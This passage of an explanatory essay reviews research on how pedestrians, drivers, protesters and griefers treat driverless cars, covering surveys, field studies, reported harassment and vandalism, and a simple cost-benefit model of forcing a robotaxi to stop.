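Earlier experiments suggest that people become less bold when a collision seems more real. Camara and Fox describe pairs of people who walked towards each other in a laboratory and behaved as though a collision were as bad as a delay of about three seconds. Only 11 percent of their actions departed from the model's best strategy. The researchers thought being watched in a very safe room had turned the exercise into a competition. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could run into them, participants cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

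### What people say they would do

A survey can cover fast roads that would be too dangerous for an experiment. In *Pedestrians' Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023) surveyed 1,003 people in the Philadelphia and Seattle areas, choosing one city known for jaywalking and one known for avoiding it. They randomly assigned each person to imagine streets where none, half or all of the cars were driverless. Each person then made 12 choices between crossing where they stood and walking to the nearest traffic lights. The road's width, speed limit, traffic and visibility varied between choices.

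The results support a weak version of Millard-Ball's prediction. People might worry less about jaywalking once driverless cars were common, but mainly in light traffic with good visibility. Large, fast roads would still strongly deter them. Overall, people said they would feel less safe with driverless cars around, even though they had been told in the survey that the cars would stop automatically. If they doubted that a car would stop, they would have little reason to step in front of it.

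*A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* (Reig, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's test cars. Those with a favourable view of technology or of Uber tended to trust the cars more. The people most confident that a robotaxi will stop may therefore be the least inclined to bother it, while hostile people may be less sure that they can do so unhurt.

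Neither study observed anyone crossing a road. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that people may not do what they say they would, and their respondents had to imagine a routine trip in an unfamiliar place. Their answers are probably better evidence of which roads deter people from jaywalking than of how many people would do it.

### Bullying and griefing on real roads

In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) borrow the word "griefing" from online gaming, where it means harassing other players, and use it for unexpected or aggressive behaviour towards driverless cars. Their examples come from field studies in which a car appeared driverless but had a hidden driver. This method lets researchers record how passers-by treat an apparently driverless car on ordinary roads while a person keeps control of it.

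The griefing in Moore and colleagues' videos ranged from playful to aggressive. They believed these were the first public videos of such behaviour, since companies had previously only mentioned incidents in passing. The paper discusses several examples to start a conversation about design. It is good evidence that griefing happens without a protest movement to organise it, but it wasn't designed to measure how common griefing is.

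Companies described similar behaviour. Eric Meyhofer, who led Uber's driverless-car work, complained that people "bully" the test cars even when they know they are on video, according to Gizmodo. Pedestrians made gestures he considered mean-spirited, and other drivers followed too closely or denied the cars their turn at four-way stops. Gizmodo also cites a New York Times report of 20 acts of vandalism against Waymo's cars in Arizona between 2017 and the end of 2018, including tyre slashing and one incident involving a gun. The crossing game predicts that drivers will take the car's turn, but it doesn't account for the rude gestures or the vandalism, which don't get anyone across the road faster.

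Other field research shows people adjusting to the car without exploiting it. In the Swiss town of Sion, video recordings show pedestrians stopping and stepping aside to let a self-driving shuttle pass. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues (2023) sent a car with a hidden driver to meet human drivers at a narrow point in the road, where one had to let the other go first. The drivers responded differently depending on whether the car sped up or slowed down, so they seem to have treated its movements as a sign of its intentions and not simply assumed that it would give way. People may still exploit such cars, but these studies show that they don't always do so.

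### When nobody is trying to stop the car

Some apparent bullying may be a misunderstanding. *The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines how self-driving cars deal with other road users. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, studying individual sequences in depth. In The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, Brown writes that the cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they encounter a perceived problem.

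Human drivers use speed to communicate. They slow down early to let someone else go first and keep a steady pace to show that they won't yield. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), which reports on Brown's later research, says that computers still struggle with this kind of social interaction. A robotaxi that hesitates may seem to be offering the right of way when its software is only uncertain. A pedestrian who responds by crossing is acting reasonably, but the car then has to wait again.

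Brown and his colleagues used footage that other people had chosen to post, and people have less reason to post a smooth trip. The study therefore can't show how many trips include an awkward stop, though it can help explain how one develops. It also suggests a remedy that is easier than threats. A car that moved off promptly and slowed down only to yield would give people fewer openings to go first by accident. Participants in Camara and Fox's virtual-reality work similarly preferred a car that made its decisions quickly.

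### Where the games stop fitting

The game of chicken describes people who want to get past the car, such as a pedestrian who steps out because the approaching car is a robotaxi, or a driver who takes the robotaxi's turn at a stop sign. The person saves a few seconds by delaying the car slightly, and then both move on. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that many studies of intersections without signals report better results from software that uses reciprocity, altruism and negotiation. These methods are useful when everyone involved is trying to get somewhere.

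Protesters who stop a driverless car want it to stay stopped. For the Safe Street Rebel members who put cones on hoods in San Francisco, a longer stop was better. Pedestrians and cars disagree only about who goes first, so either can yield and still complete the trip. But a car that yields to a protester, who doesn't want it to move at all, gives the protester what they want.

The threat of a collision also deters only people the car might hit. By the time the car responds to a cone on its hood, the person who put it there may be back on the pavement. Someone aiming a laser is at the roadside, and whoever left two boxes beside a narrow lane may no longer be there. Programming the car to keep driving in these cases would not deter the person responsible, and it might hurt someone else.

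Only a person who blocks the car with their own body is still playing a game of chicken. Even then, they may refuse to yield, which Millard-Ball said a driverless car could never do. If the car creeps forward, a teenager showing off to friends might move, but a committed protester probably wouldn't, and the car would have to stop.

Milder penalties that deter an impatient pedestrian could encourage griefers, who tease the car to see what it will do. Sounding the horn gives them a reaction, and a jet of water would make a better video than a parked Waymo.

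A better model for a protester or a griefer weighs what they gain from the stop against the effort and the risk of legal penalties. Let *B* be the value of the stop to the person causing it, *E* the effort, *r* the chance of getting caught and *F* the cost of the punishment. Forcing a stop is worthwhile to them if:

*B* > *E* + *rF*

Nothing in this sum depends on whether the car would hit anyone. If the person wants to block the road for as long as possible, an operator can still affect *B* by getting the car moving sooner. In the earlier illustration, if each stop cost $10 instead of $50, an attacker would have to force five times as many stops to do the same damage. Shorter stops would also be less rewarding for a protester. They would matter much less to someone who only wanted to see whether the car would stop, because that person finds out in the first few seconds.
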